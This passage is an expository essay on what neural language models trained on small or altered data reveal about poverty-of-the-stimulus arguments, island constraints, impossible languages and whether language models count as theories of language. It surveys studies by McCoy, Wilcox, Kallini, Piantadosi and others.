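Linguists disagree about whether a network's successes or failures at learning grammar are more informative. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman think successes are, because a failure may be due to the present state of the technology. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, think failures are. They argue that networks are known for finding shortcuts, so a success may not be genuine, whereas a failure proves that this network, trained in this way, is a poor model of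 a child. The two positions are compatible, because a genuine success counts against the claim that no general learner could learn grammar from text, while a failure counts against a particular network as a model of how children learn.

### Teaching networks to ask questions

In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks to copy statements and turn them into questions, using a miniature English of 66 words. The training questions came only from sentences for which the structural rule and the word-order rule give the same answer, such as *the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep*. Sentences like *the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak* appeared in training only as statements to copy. The researchers then tested the networks on turning these into questions. A network that began its question with *can* was following the structural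 rule, and one that began with *will* was following the word-order rule.

They tested six network designs on two versions of the language, with 100 networks for each combination, or 1,200 in total. One design, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, strongly favoured the structural rule. Attention, which later became central to the transformer, gives a network access to earlier words. The GRU without attention chose the first auxiliary almost every time, as did most networks of another common type. The two simplest designs often produced an auxiliary that was not in the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald later summarised these networks as having learned the word-order rule, which is true of several designs but not all six.

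All six designs chose the structural rule more often when the miniature language had subject–verb agreement, which is a further clue that sentences have structure. Networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting values could behave very differently. A follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), found that recurrent networks did not reliably arrive at the structural rule, while networks that received each sentence with its tree structure already marked did.

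Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, used the data from that follow-up but trained transformers to predict every word, including those in the statement before the question. In the earlier studies, training corrected the network only for errors in the question. For *my walrus does move the dogs that do wait*, followed by the matching question, the new training required 21 predictions instead of 10.

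On the sentences that distinguish the two rules, a network that follows the word-order rule scores 0% and one that follows the structural rule scores 100%. Transformers trained to predict every word averaged about 75% over five runs, and some runs reached 100%. Ahuja's team compared this training objective with four others on five tasks, including forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. Only training to predict every word gave good results on all five tasks. A recurrent network also switched to the structural rule when trained this way.

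The improvement came long after the networks had mastered the practice sentences. Ahuja's team switched off parts of a half-trained transformer that scored only 30% on the deciding sentences. Depending on which parts they left on, it scored 100% or 0%. The transformer contained both rules and kept both to the end of training, although its behaviour moved towards the structural rule. When the researchers added 10,000 deciding examples to the training data, they could no longer find any part that followed the word-order rule.

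Why would a network with no preference for structure built in choose the structural rule? Ahuja's team borrowed an answer from Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), who had compared grammars by a formula from probability theory:

P(grammar | text) ∝ P(grammar) × P(text | grammar).

The first factor on the right is larger for simpler grammars, and the second is larger for grammars that predict the text better. A grammar with phrases can use one rule for *the newt who will sleep* wherever it occurs, but a grammar based on word order needs separate rules for the start and the end of the sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase grammar has a simplicity score of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and gives the text a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and that the corresponding numbers for the word-order grammar are 2⁻¹⁵⁰ and 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. The products are 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹¹³⁰, so the phrase grammar is about a billion times as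 probable, even though it predicts the text less well.

In the tests by Ahuja's team, transformers tended to generalize by structure when the phrase grammar won this comparison, and failed to in a case where the word-order grammar won. This is a correlation, and the researchers wrote the competing grammars themselves. Still, it shows how a general preference for simplicity could produce the structural generalization that generative grammar attributes to an inborn constraint.

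The result has not carried over to the kind of speech children hear. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks and transformers, also by next-word prediction, on 8.5 million words that adults had said to or around American children. The networks scored above 90% on most of the other points of grammar tested.

The test for questions was stricter than usual. Yedetore's team made six questions from *The dog who has seen a boy did try* by putting *has* or *did* at the front and deleting one auxiliary or neither from its original place. Both kinds of network most often ranked *Has the dog who has seen a boy try?* as the most probable. They ranked the correct question, *Did the dog who has seen a boy try?*, first less often than all but one of the other versions. More than 70% of the time, the most probable version depended at least partly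 on word order. In another experiment, the team trained the networks to turn statements into questions, and they again followed the word-order rule more often than the structural one. Their choices also varied with the particular auxiliaries in the sentence, in ways that neither rule predicts.

Next-word prediction alone is therefore not enough to produce the structural rule. Ahuja's artificial data consisted of very regular sentences, half of them paired with their questions, and the networks went through them 24 times. Real conversation with toddlers is much messier. Yedetore and colleagues also cite studies in which models trained on huge amounts of internet text handled yes/no questions well, although the models and tests differed too much for a clean comparison. They concluded that children must have stronger biases than these networks or use information beyond the words. Children hear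 intonation, see what people are talking about and have someone to talk to, none of which the networks had. But the networks had the advantage of receiving speech already divided into words.

### Islands

Pullum and Scholz did not discuss another favourite example of generative grammar. In *I know what the lion devoured yesterday*, the word *what* belongs in the empty place after *devoured*. Linguists call *what* the filler and the empty place the gap. The two can be far apart, as in *I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night*. But some places do not allow a gap, so English speakers don't say *I know what the reader complained after the librarian lost*. In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross named these places islands, because a question word cannot leave them.

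Island constraints look like a strong case for inborn knowledge. They apply to a seemingly arbitrary set of structures, similar constraints recur in many languages, and parents do not explain them. Children cannot conclude that a gap is impossible in a particular position just because they have never heard one there, since they have not heard most possible sentences either.

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, tested whether language models learn them. They built their test from sets of four sentences:

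| | With a gap | Without a gap |
|---|---|---|
| ***what*** | *I know what the lion devoured yesterday.* | ✗ *I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday.* |
| ***that*** | ✗ *I know that the lion devoured yesterday.* | *I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday.* |

The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word, so less probable words have higher surprisal. If the model has learned that a gap needs a filler, *yesterday* should have lower surprisal after *what the lion devoured* than after *that the lion devoured*. In one set of test sentences the difference was about 4 bits, which means that the filler made the words after the gap about 16 times as probable (2⁴ = 16). *What* should also raise the surprisal of *the gazelle*, which fills the place where the gap could be. Inside an island, both differences should shrink towards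 zero, since a filler outside cannot belong to a gap inside.

A simpler possible explanation is that a model loses track of earlier words in a complicated sentence. To test this, Wilcox's team used sentences such as *The actress got mad after they insulted her performance*, where the pronoun is inside an island. The models favored *her* over *his* as strongly there as in simple sentences, so they had not lost track of the actress. The island specifically weakened the link between filler and gap.

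The team tested four neural models and, for comparison, an n-gram model that uses only the previous four words. All four neural models passed for three kinds of island, including the one in the librarian example. For a fourth kind, GPT-2's result was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance, and for a fifth only two of the neural models passed. The n-gram model did not learn even the basic link between fillers and gaps. The neural models also still predicted a gap after four or five layers of embedded clauses, as in *the count remembered the lady reported the guard said*…, although about 100,000 sentences of recorded speech to children contained only nine with four layers.

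The researchers assumed that a child hears 30,000 words a day, or about 11 million a year. They therefore compared the smallest neural model, which was trained on 90 million words, to an eight-year-old. GPT-3 was trained on as many words as a person would hear in about 100 lifetimes. The smallest model did about as well as GPT-3, so the extra text made little difference here. The researchers concluded that their results count against the poverty of the stimulus argument for this construction.

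Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, disagreed. They accepted that networks are useful for finding out what the evidence warrants, which linguists had always found hard to judge, but they looked at harder cases of the same construction. In some sentences, a gap that would be forbidden alone becomes acceptable because the sentence has another gap. *I know what the man bought and the painting depicted* is fine with two gaps but becomes unacceptable if only one is filled. *I know which letter you burned without reading* also has two gaps, because *which letter* is the object of both verbs. Models that had read roughly as much as a child hears did not handle such sentences adequately. One model improved considerably when the researchers added examples of these constructions to its training text.

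That last result supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument better than if the network had simply failed to learn the pattern. If the network can learn the pattern but ordinary text does not contain enough examples, then the stimulus is poor, at least for that network. Wilcox's results still stand for the simpler islands. The dispute has moved from whether general learners can acquire any of this to which parts need more evidence than children get.

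### Ten million words a year

The models in most headlines were trained on far more words than any child hears, so we can infer little from their success about what a child could learn by the age of five. Kodner and colleagues put a child's input at no more than about 10 million words a year, or at most 50 million by age five. They note that most three-year-olds use fewer than a thousand different words yet mostly obey the grammar of their language. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion word pieces, roughly 6,000 times what a five-year-old has heard, and Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion, about 300,000 times as much.

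Piantadosi thought that training on small datasets would inevitably improve. Kodner and colleagues, replying to him, doubted it because the field had always advanced by using more text and the companies had no reason to change. But linguists could train small models themselves. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training a small research model at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity.

The best-known effort of this kind is the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023 and limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter category. The organisers reported that the best entries in the first year scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by presenting simpler material first, but this mostly failed to help. The gains came chiefly from better network designs and training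 methods.

Before the competition, Kodner's team had raised two objections to this sort of evidence. The first was that 100 million words is about what a ten-year-old has heard, while English-speaking children master agreement and most major sentence patterns by three or four, after hearing about a third as much. The 10-million-word category largely meets this objection. The second concerned BLiMP, the 2020 set of sentence pairs that the competition would use as part of its test. In two-thirds of BLiMP's pairs for subject–verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*, the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model could therefore get every agreement pair right by following the leftmost noun, without any knowledge of phrases. This objection doesn't apply to Wilcox's island tests, which included controls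 for simpler explanations, but it makes an overall BLiMP score weak support for an existence proof.

Children also learn grammar differently. English-speaking children often say *feeled* for *felt*, sometimes after a period of getting the verb right, so their accuracy dips before it recovers. Kodner and colleagues report that errors of this kind make up 5–10% of children's attempts in English, German and Spanish. The opposite error, such as *wang* for *winged* by analogy with *sing* and *sang*, is far rarer, at about 0.2% in English. From the 1980s to the 2020s, networks trained on verb forms repeatedly failed to reproduce this pattern, even as their accuracy rose. Most of these networks were built just for verb endings, so they are only indirect evidence about language models.

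In 2026 commentaries on Futrell and Mahowald's article, McDermott-Hinman and Feiman, and also Howitt and Lidz, argued that models and children learn in fundamentally different ways. Lampinen pointed out that the text on the internet lacks much of the variety in a child's experience. Futrell and Mahowald accept the differences and want more experiments on small models. They say it would be informative to find structures that the models can't learn from a human amount of data. They also think a model that learns in a strange way can still show how language learning is possible. This is a fair defence of the existence proof, which never depended on how the models learn, but it gives no reason to think that children learn as the models do.

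### Every learner has biases

The five-step argument began with a choice between data-driven and innately primed learning. Pullum and Scholz remarked in a footnote that this choice might be a false one, and Perfors and her co-authors wanted to replace it with an account of how inborn biases and general learning interact. The experiments on questions support them. McCoy's networks received the same sentences but learned different rules depending on their design, so the data alone did not determine which rule they learned. Something in the design also influenced the result, although nobody had intended it to.

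Kodner's team makes this point using computational learning theory, a branch of mathematics. One of its central results is that, with practical amounts of time and data, no learner can acquire every language that a computer could describe, whatever kind of examples it receives. A learner with little data must rule out or disfavour most of the possibilities in advance. Piantadosi had described language models as "relatively unconstrained", but had also suggested that some built-in biases might help them learn from less text. Kodner and colleagues ask what such biases would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar" that he had rejected.

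The mathematics shows that a learner needs some biases, but not that those biases must be specific to language. A transformer's biases do not restrict it to language, and engineers have used related networks to model handwriting and stock prices. Futrell and Mahowald think the biases that matter are mostly soft preferences, such as a preference for keeping words that predict each other close together, whereas generative grammar has usually assumed hard limits on what a child can consider. They add that such preferences may well be innate, and that some could be specific to language. Their critics Rawski and Heinz object that every learner also has hard limits and that the biases in question belong to particular network designs, so the contrast between soft and hard, or general and specific, explains little. This seems to dismiss the contrast too quickly, because researchers can test whether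 a bias helps with language alone or with many kinds of material.

Yedetore and colleagues' results rule out the idea that every learner that captures the statistics of children's input will generalize as children do. Either some general-purpose learners can do so and others cannot, or only a learner with a built-in preference for hierarchical structure can. They leaned towards a built-in preference, reasoning that recurrent networks and transformers were the best general-purpose learners available and had failed. But other general-purpose learners might still succeed, and Ahuja's team soon found that changing the training objective could alter the result on artificial data. No one has yet shown that a network can learn the structural rule for questions from the words a three-year-old hears.

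## Impossible languages as a test

The networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech addressed to children learned less from it than a child does. A network could also differ from a child by learning too much, including rules that no child would pick up. An impossible language is an invented language with rules that, as far as linguists know, no human language has.

To build one, take English and change only the way it forms negatives. English puts *not* after the first auxiliary. The invented language puts it after the third word:

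| Statement | English | Invented language |
|---|---|---|
| *The dog will bite the postman* | *The dog will not bite the postman* | *The dog will not bite the postman* |
| *My old dog will bite the postman* | *My old dog will not bite the postman* | *My old dog not will bite the postman* |
| *Dogs will bite postmen in summer* | *Dogs will not bite postmen in summer* | *Dogs will bite not postmen in summer* |

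The first sentence comes out the same by chance. In the others, *not* lands in a place unrelated to the subject or the verb. A programmer could write this rule in one line, but generative grammarians hold that a child could never acquire it as grammar. In their view, the inborn system behind language joins words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, applies its rules to those units, and cannot count words. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) quotes Chomsky's 1991 claim that anyone who knows something about universal grammar can "readily design languages that will be unattainable by the language faculty".

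A language that nobody speaks may still be possible in this sense. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) gives the example of an English in which people say every sentence four times. It doesn't exist, but we can't learn anything about grammar from its absence.

### Can people learn them?

In 1993 Neil Smith, Ianthi Tsimpli and colleagues reported teaching an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages but impaired general abilities, and to a group of ordinary adults. Everyone learned the parts of Epun that resembled real languages. Only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing its subject and verb. Nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of the sentence. The researchers concluded that Christopher had only his gift for language to rely on, while the others could also use general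 reasoning. *Language Re-generation* (2026) describes this evidence as limited, because the study centred on one person.

The best-known evidence comes from brain imaging. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with "unreal" rules that used the same vocabulary. One unreal rule put the negative after the third word, and another formed a question by reversing the word order of the statement. Activity in Broca's area, a brain region that neuroscientists associate with syntax, increased over time only when participants were learning the real rules.

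The participants also learned the unreal rules. Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, note that they mastered both kinds and differed only in responding faster on the real ones. According to Futrell and Mahowald, they learned the altered Italian about as accurately and as quickly as real Italian. So adults can learn a third-word rule, at least for negation. The study supports the narrower claim that the brain handles such a rule differently. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), who are critics of language models, also describe the human evidence this way in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, as a progressive inhibition of the brain's language networks.

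The claim about children is stronger, and the evidence for it is less direct. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language models are not about natural language* that children are incapable of acquiring patterns based on linear order. Crain and Nakayama's experiment on questions shows that children who hear English don't adopt a word-order rule, but it doesn't show what they would do if everyone around them used one. Nobody can test this, because raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*.

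### Chomsky's claim about the models

In 1988, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that a neural network for English past tenses could just as well have formed the past by spelling the verb backwards, which no language does. Chomsky and others later extended the objection to language models, arguing that if a model learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, its success with English doesn't help explain why people speak languages like English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes an email to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in which Chomsky compared such a model to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes", which covers every known law of nature but also everything that can't happen.

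A 2023 *New York Times* essay made the claim famous. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues reported that Chomsky and his allies had cited one experimental paper as evidence for it, the one by Mitchell and Bowers.

That experiment used a recurrent network and about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. The researchers altered each training sentence from a random point onwards in one of three ways: reversing the rest of the sentence, inserting one word 23 times in a row, or replacing every later word according to a fixed, scrambled dictionary. Then they gave the network the usual test of subject–verb agreement. In the second version, it had to match *barks* to *The dog* across 23 repetitions of *bark*.

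The network was right 79.3% of the time whether it was trained on ordinary English or the reversed version. It scored 73.2% with the repeated word and 75.6% with the scrambled dictionary, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that such a network can handle agreement in very strange sentences. But agreement is only one point of grammar, and the best language models had already replaced this type of network with the transformer.

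### Altered Englishes

Kallini and colleagues used a transformer, the smallest version of GPT-2, and trained it from scratch on altered versions of the BabyLM text. They arranged their languages on a rough scale from the plainly absurd to the merely suspicious:

- **Shuffled:** The words come in random order, or in an order fixed by the length of the sentence, or in an order scrambled only within short stretches.
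- **Reversed:** The whole sentence runs backwards, or the part after a marker does.
- **Counting:** The marker that makes a verb singular or plural comes four words, or four word pieces, after the verb. *He cleans his very messy bookshelf* becomes *He clean his very messy bookshelf S*.

They measured learning by perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely word pieces.

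Across five training runs per language, the unaltered version in each group always had the lowest perplexity. Random order was hardest, followed by the orders that depended on sentence length. The reversed languages came much closer to their baseline. For the counting languages, the researchers called the differences "quite minimal", so they looked at the markers alone. GPT-2 learned to predict a marker four words after the verb, but less well than one directly after the verb.

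The researchers suggest that the model prefers information locality, in which words that help predict each other stand close together. Their design can't separate this from a preference for phrases. A marker directly after the verb is closer to it than one four words later, so a learner with no notion of phrases would also prefer the closer marker. In 2025 Tim Hunter made the related criticism that the study does not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrase structure, and he proposed new pairs of languages that would allow this comparison.

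### More languages and larger models

Yang and colleagues repeated the shuffling and reversing experiments in 12 languages from four families, using translations of the same sentences so that every model read the same content. In 11 languages, perplexity averaged over training was lower for the real version than for every altered version. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring word pieces made no significant difference. By the end of training, the gaps had shrunk or vanished for some altered versions, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese. The pattern did not always hold between languages, since English with its word pieces scrambled in groups of three was easier for the model than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic.

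Ziv and colleagues got a different result. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each, for 54 comparisons. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). In most comparisons the two learning curves were nearly identical. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but reversing the whole sentence did so in only two.

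The two teams made different technical choices. Ziv and colleagues split text into words at the spaces, whereas Yang and colleagues used word pieces fitted to each language. The teams also used different amounts of text and different training schedules. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could change the result, but add that a measure of what is humanly learnable should not be so sensitive to them, which seems right. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that points the other way again. GPT-2 finished training with an average error of 0.83 on ordinary English and 1.81 on reversed English, but with only one run of each.

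In another experiment, Yang and colleagues found a more basic flaw in perplexity as a measure of learning. They rewrote noun phrases in four languages to follow one fixed order throughout. Two of the orders, including *books three the interesting* (for *the three interesting books*), are not the normal order in any known language. All the rewritten languages had lower perplexity than the real ones, though the difference was significant only in English. Even English rewritten to always follow its own usual order had lower perplexity than real English. The likely reason is that real languages have exceptions, such as *a beautiful five days*, and a rigid rule makes text more predictable. So low perplexity can mean that a language is easy to learn or just that it is monotonous. When the researchers tested whether each model preferred the order it had been trained on, the models for the two unknown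 orders did worse than those for the real languages.

All these studies used small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried most of the same altered versions of English on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity over unaltered English.

| Altered English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
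|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Order fixed by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |

The largest model learned the counting rule almost as well as English, much as Chomsky had said it would. Random order stayed hard because it has no rule to learn. Jia and colleagues think that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, but earlier training could be a simpler explanation for much of the result. The larger models had already trained on trillions of word pieces of ordinary text before the researchers gave them about 10 million words of altered English. Like the German speakers in Musso and colleagues' study, they already knew a real language when they started learning the impossible one. Their success shows what a network can learn after that experience,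 but it is weak evidence about the preferences a network starts with.

### What the results mean

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) state their conclusion in the title of their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. By their count, only two of the languages in Kallini and colleagues' study were clearly harder than English. One had random word order, and therefore no structure. In the other, the order depended on sentence length, which amounts to learning a separate language for each length, so anyone would expect it to be hard. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that an algorithm that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. Since every learner therefore finds some languages difficult, they conclude that showing a model does proves nothing. In their view, a model that learns even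 one structured impossible language is enough to refute the claim that language models are adequate models of human learning.

Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the disputed study, correctly reply that every altered version in it was harder to learn than English. Bowers and Mitchell are also right that several were nearly as easy. The two sides disagree about how large a gap matters, and nobody has given a threshold. Futrell and Mahowald also deny that a useful model must learn only possible languages. They cite the adults in Musso and colleagues' study, who would be disqualified as well if learning a third-word rule disqualified a learner.

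Generative linguists answer that the adults used some other part of the mind. Researchers can check whether networks do something similar by looking inside them. Kallini and colleagues did this for the counting languages. They swapped a network's internal state for a singular subject with its state for a plural one and saw which swaps changed the verb marker. The networks trained on the counting rules tracked the subject in the same way as the one trained on the natural rule. Mitchell and Bowers found in 2020 that a single network used largely overlapping connections for natural and unnatural sentences, and took this as a sign that its knowledge was unlike a person's. Nobody has found in a network the kind of separation that the brain scans showed, and this seems to me a better argument for the critics than the learning curves.

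Even if a model could also learn a third-word rule, it would still be relevant, because Wilcox's results on islands would still show that a general learner can pick up certain constraints from text. But the models' own preferences could no longer explain why human languages are the way they are. Kallini and Potts want that explanation, and they treat the mismatches as something to work on. Transformers have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text, which makes counting easy for them. Kallini and Potts propose weakening that memory and testing whether the weakened networks separate real languages from impossible ones more sharply. They would also drop the assumption that a learner either learns a language or doesn't, since they think human learning is a matter of degree.

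Bowers and Mitchell think there is already a decisive result. Ziv and colleagues would have counted it as evidence against the generative view if altering a language had affected the model more than switching from one real language to another, but it had less effect. Kallini and colleagues invited their opponents to name more informative impossible languages, and Hunter's pairs are one response. Futrell and Mahowald decline to treat the matter as a pass-or-fail test, so it is hard to say what result would change their minds.

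Before these experiments, linguists could argue about what a learner without universal grammar would do with an impossible language, but they had few such learners to test. Now a researcher can train one in an afternoon. All the networks in Ziv and colleagues' study took about 81 hours of computing on graphics chips. Other researchers have begun to use the altered languages as a routine check. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses them to test whether a special way of preparing a network before training gives it more human preferences. Human evidence is still limited. Adults in a laboratory bring their own languages with them, and there are no human learning curves for most of the languages on which researchers have trained GPT-2.

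## Are language models theories of language?

Researchers who want a network to explain something about the human mind care most about whether it prefers the languages people speak. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at UC Berkeley, made the boldest claim that a network can explain this in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that a trained language model is itself a theory of language, and a better one than generative grammar had produced in half a century. He posted the paper in early 2023 on LingBuzz, an online archive that generative linguists use for their drafts. The paper begins by demonstrating what ChatGPT could do. When he asked it how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, it wrote a story about a colony that builds its own warship and arms it with miniature torpedoes.

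### Theories made of numbers

How could billions of numbers be a theory? Piantadosi's example is a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* as 1/*r* or as 1/*r*². The physicist can put both laws into one formula,

F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²,

and look for the value of α that fits the measurements best. At a distance of 2, the laws predict forces of 0.5 and 0.25. If the measured force is 0.26 (an invented figure), α comes out at 0.04, close to zero, and the 1/*r*² law wins. By choosing a number, the physicist has chosen a theory.

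Piantadosi thinks training a language model does the same thing on an enormous scale. Every setting of the parameters is a possible theory of language, and training searches for the one that makes the text most probable. The winner is hard to read, but he denies that this disqualifies it. He rewrote the gravity formula as

F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ),

which is the same equation in disguise. Scientists tune models of hurricanes and epidemics to data in much this way, he wrote, but "for sequences of words, everyone seems to lose their mind".

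He then went through the principles of generative grammar that engineers had done without:

| Generative principle | What Piantadosi sees in the models |
|---|---|
| Syntax is a system of its own, separate from meaning | The same list of numbers carries a word's grammar and its meaning |
| Probability says nothing useful about grammar | Better probabilities are all the network trains for |
| Grammar consists of strict rules | Many influences add up by degrees, and strict patterns emerge as extreme cases |
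| Learning needs inborn limits on possible grammars | A network that could fit a vast range of patterns still learns English |
| Grammar is minimal and comes from one simple operation | The model has billions of parameters and memorises many phrases |
| Language is above all an instrument of thought | Models write good grammar but reason poorly |

Most of these are claims about what is possible. A network that learns grammar and meaning together shows that a learner can do so, but children may still keep them separate. The claim about thought has held up worst, because it relied on the weak reasoning of early models and later ones reason far better. Piantadosi also had evidence from people, since some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics and find their way around.

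Piantadosi had a stronger reply to Chomsky's old objection that no child could learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of a hundred million seconds. A human brain has about 80 billion neurons, and even at a thousand connections each, that makes 80 trillion connections, or 800,000 for every second of childhood. The 3 billion letters of the human genome cannot specify them all. Children learn anyway, so something must be wrong with the objection. He argues that the parameters are not independent, so a single sentence with its subject before its verb can shift millions of them at once.

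Piantadosi also complained that generative linguists did not compete on SyntaxGym, an online collection of grammar tests where anyone can enter a model. A version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90%, and as far as he could tell nobody had entered a grammar from Minimalism, the programme Chomsky began in the 1990s to reduce grammar to as little machinery as possible. But he credited Chomsky's tradition with lasting discoveries, such as Ross's islands, and admitted that the models were trained on thousands of times more language than any child hears.

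### Prediction and explanation

Rawski and Baumont replied in a single page that the argument was a fallacy. A model that behaves like people need not work like them, just as a wet person has not necessarily been swimming. Piantadosi accepted the logic but denied that it mattered, because no scientific theory follows deductively from its data. If a steam engine behaves as thermodynamics predicts, for example, an engineer has good reason to believe thermodynamics more strongly.

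If a language model behaves like a person, how strongly that suggests the two work alike depends on how many other mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Kodner and colleagues compare two clocks with identical faces, one digital and one analogue inside. Someone who had opened only the digital one would be wrong to assume that the other worked the same way. They think there is already enough evidence that networks and people differ inside. GPT-3 could look back over about 2,000 word pieces with perfect recall, which no listener can do, and neuroscientists doubt that brains could learn by the method engineers use to adjust a network's parameters.

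Katzir tested whether language models, like people, have a competence separate from their performance. Few people understand *The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang* at first, but many work it out with time, so they must already have had the competence. Katzir asked GPT-3.5 what the mouse and the cat did, told it to think longer, and got no better answer. He concluded that such models have no competence separate from their performance, so anything they get wrong lies outside their competence.

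The distinction is stronger than the experiment Katzir based on it. He noted that GPT-4 generally handled these sentences, and telling GPT-3.5 to think longer gave it no extra computation before its next word. Newer reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better on hard problems when they can write more of them. The davinci models also had knowledge they could not use, since they assigned sensible probabilities to sentences they misjudged when asked. Katzir also claimed, on similar evidence, that the models cannot tell an improbable sentence from an ungrammatical one. ChatGPT continued *The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday* with the ungrammatical *are* rather than *destroys*, which is odd but grammatical. That was one error by one model, and the minimal-pair experiments are better evidence.

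Katzir's argument from the world's languages is harder to answer. If English had a word *gleeb*, *Gleeb boys smoke* could mean that there are more boys than smokers. That meaning is simple, and the verb *outnumber* expresses it. But no language seems to have a word like *every*, *some* or *most* that works this way. With those words, smokers who are not boys don't affect whether the sentence is true. Generative linguists explain this restriction by inborn constraints, and Katzir saw nothing in a language model that would produce it. Piantadosi replied that researchers had derived the restriction from more general principles, and that studies of whether children learn words that follow it more easily had mixed results. His reply makes innateness one hypothesis among several, but it doesn't show that any language model predicts the restriction.

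Kodner and colleagues' main argument is about explanation. In English, *I say she walks* is grammatical and *I say she walk* is not. In a generative account, the verb copies person and number from its subject, and sentence structure determines which noun is the subject. The same account predicts that no language will make a verb agree with whichever noun comes third. A network may get every English verb right, yet a linguist may learn nothing from it about other languages. They add that the tests of language models exist only because linguists had worked out what to test.

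They draw an analogy with astronomy. Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, which added circles upon circles to the planets' paths, fitted the observations better than Copernicus's model did at first, but Copernicus was on the right track. They also reject the gravity example, because the physicist already had two laws and used α only to choose between them. They consider the three-body problem a closer parallel. No general formula describes how three bodies move under one another's gravity, and neural networks now predict the motion well, but nobody proposes to replace Newton's laws with them.

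This is the best of the analogies, but it also exposes a weakness on the linguists' side. Newton's laws are complete enough that a computer can work out the motion of three bodies step by step. No generative grammar describes English that completely. Piantadosi made a similar point about Copernicus. Physicists went beyond an elegant idea and built the Large Hadron Collider for $9 billion and the James Webb telescope for $10 billion to test their theories against measurements.

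In *A Response to Piantadosi (2023)*, Milway objected first that an approach is neither true nor false, so nobody can refute one. Piantadosi pointed out that people do speak of the refutation of behaviourism. Milway's other objections are more substantial. One is that models of hurricanes and epidemics contain equations that physicists and biologists had already worked out, so they are no precedent for doing without theory. Another is that Chomsky never denied that a statistical model with enough data could predict better than any scientific theory, but objected that it would learn impossible languages just as well. Milway also remarked that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's design secret, so outsiders could not rule out that it runs on a generative grammar. That is true of ChatGPT, but researchers had run many of the grammar tests on GPT-2, whose design is public.

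Milway asked how a model could replace Chomsky's approach when nobody could say how it forms a question correctly. Piantadosi admitted that nobody yet could, but he doubted that every phenomenon has an explanation simple enough for people to grasp, and gave the price of a share on the stock market as an example. He also thought that Chomsky's explanations left basic assumptions unexplained. Minimalists attribute sentence structure to an operation called Merge, which joins two items into a set, and they justify Merge by its simplicity. Piantadosi asked by what measure Merge is simpler than the mathematics of a neural network. He compared the situation to Newton's law of gravity, which is great science even though Newton did not explain why gravity follows that law and not another. The comparison helps Piantadosi less than he thought, because Newton's law is short and anyone can use it to work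 out something new.

### A concession from inside

Cristiano Chesi, a generative linguist in Pavia, thought Piantadosi was ruthless and that generative linguists deserved it. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), he recalled a meeting he had helped to organise in 2013. Leading syntacticians were to list the field's open problems, as the mathematician David Hilbert had done for mathematics in 1900. After sixteen talks they could not fit the problems into one consistent framework, because the solution to one problem often contradicted the assumptions behind another.

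Chesi put Chomsky's three standards for a theory into a form that researchers could measure:

- **Observational adequacy:** The theory generates all the sentences that speakers accept and no others.
- **Descriptive adequacy:** It covers more of the data with fewer instructions.
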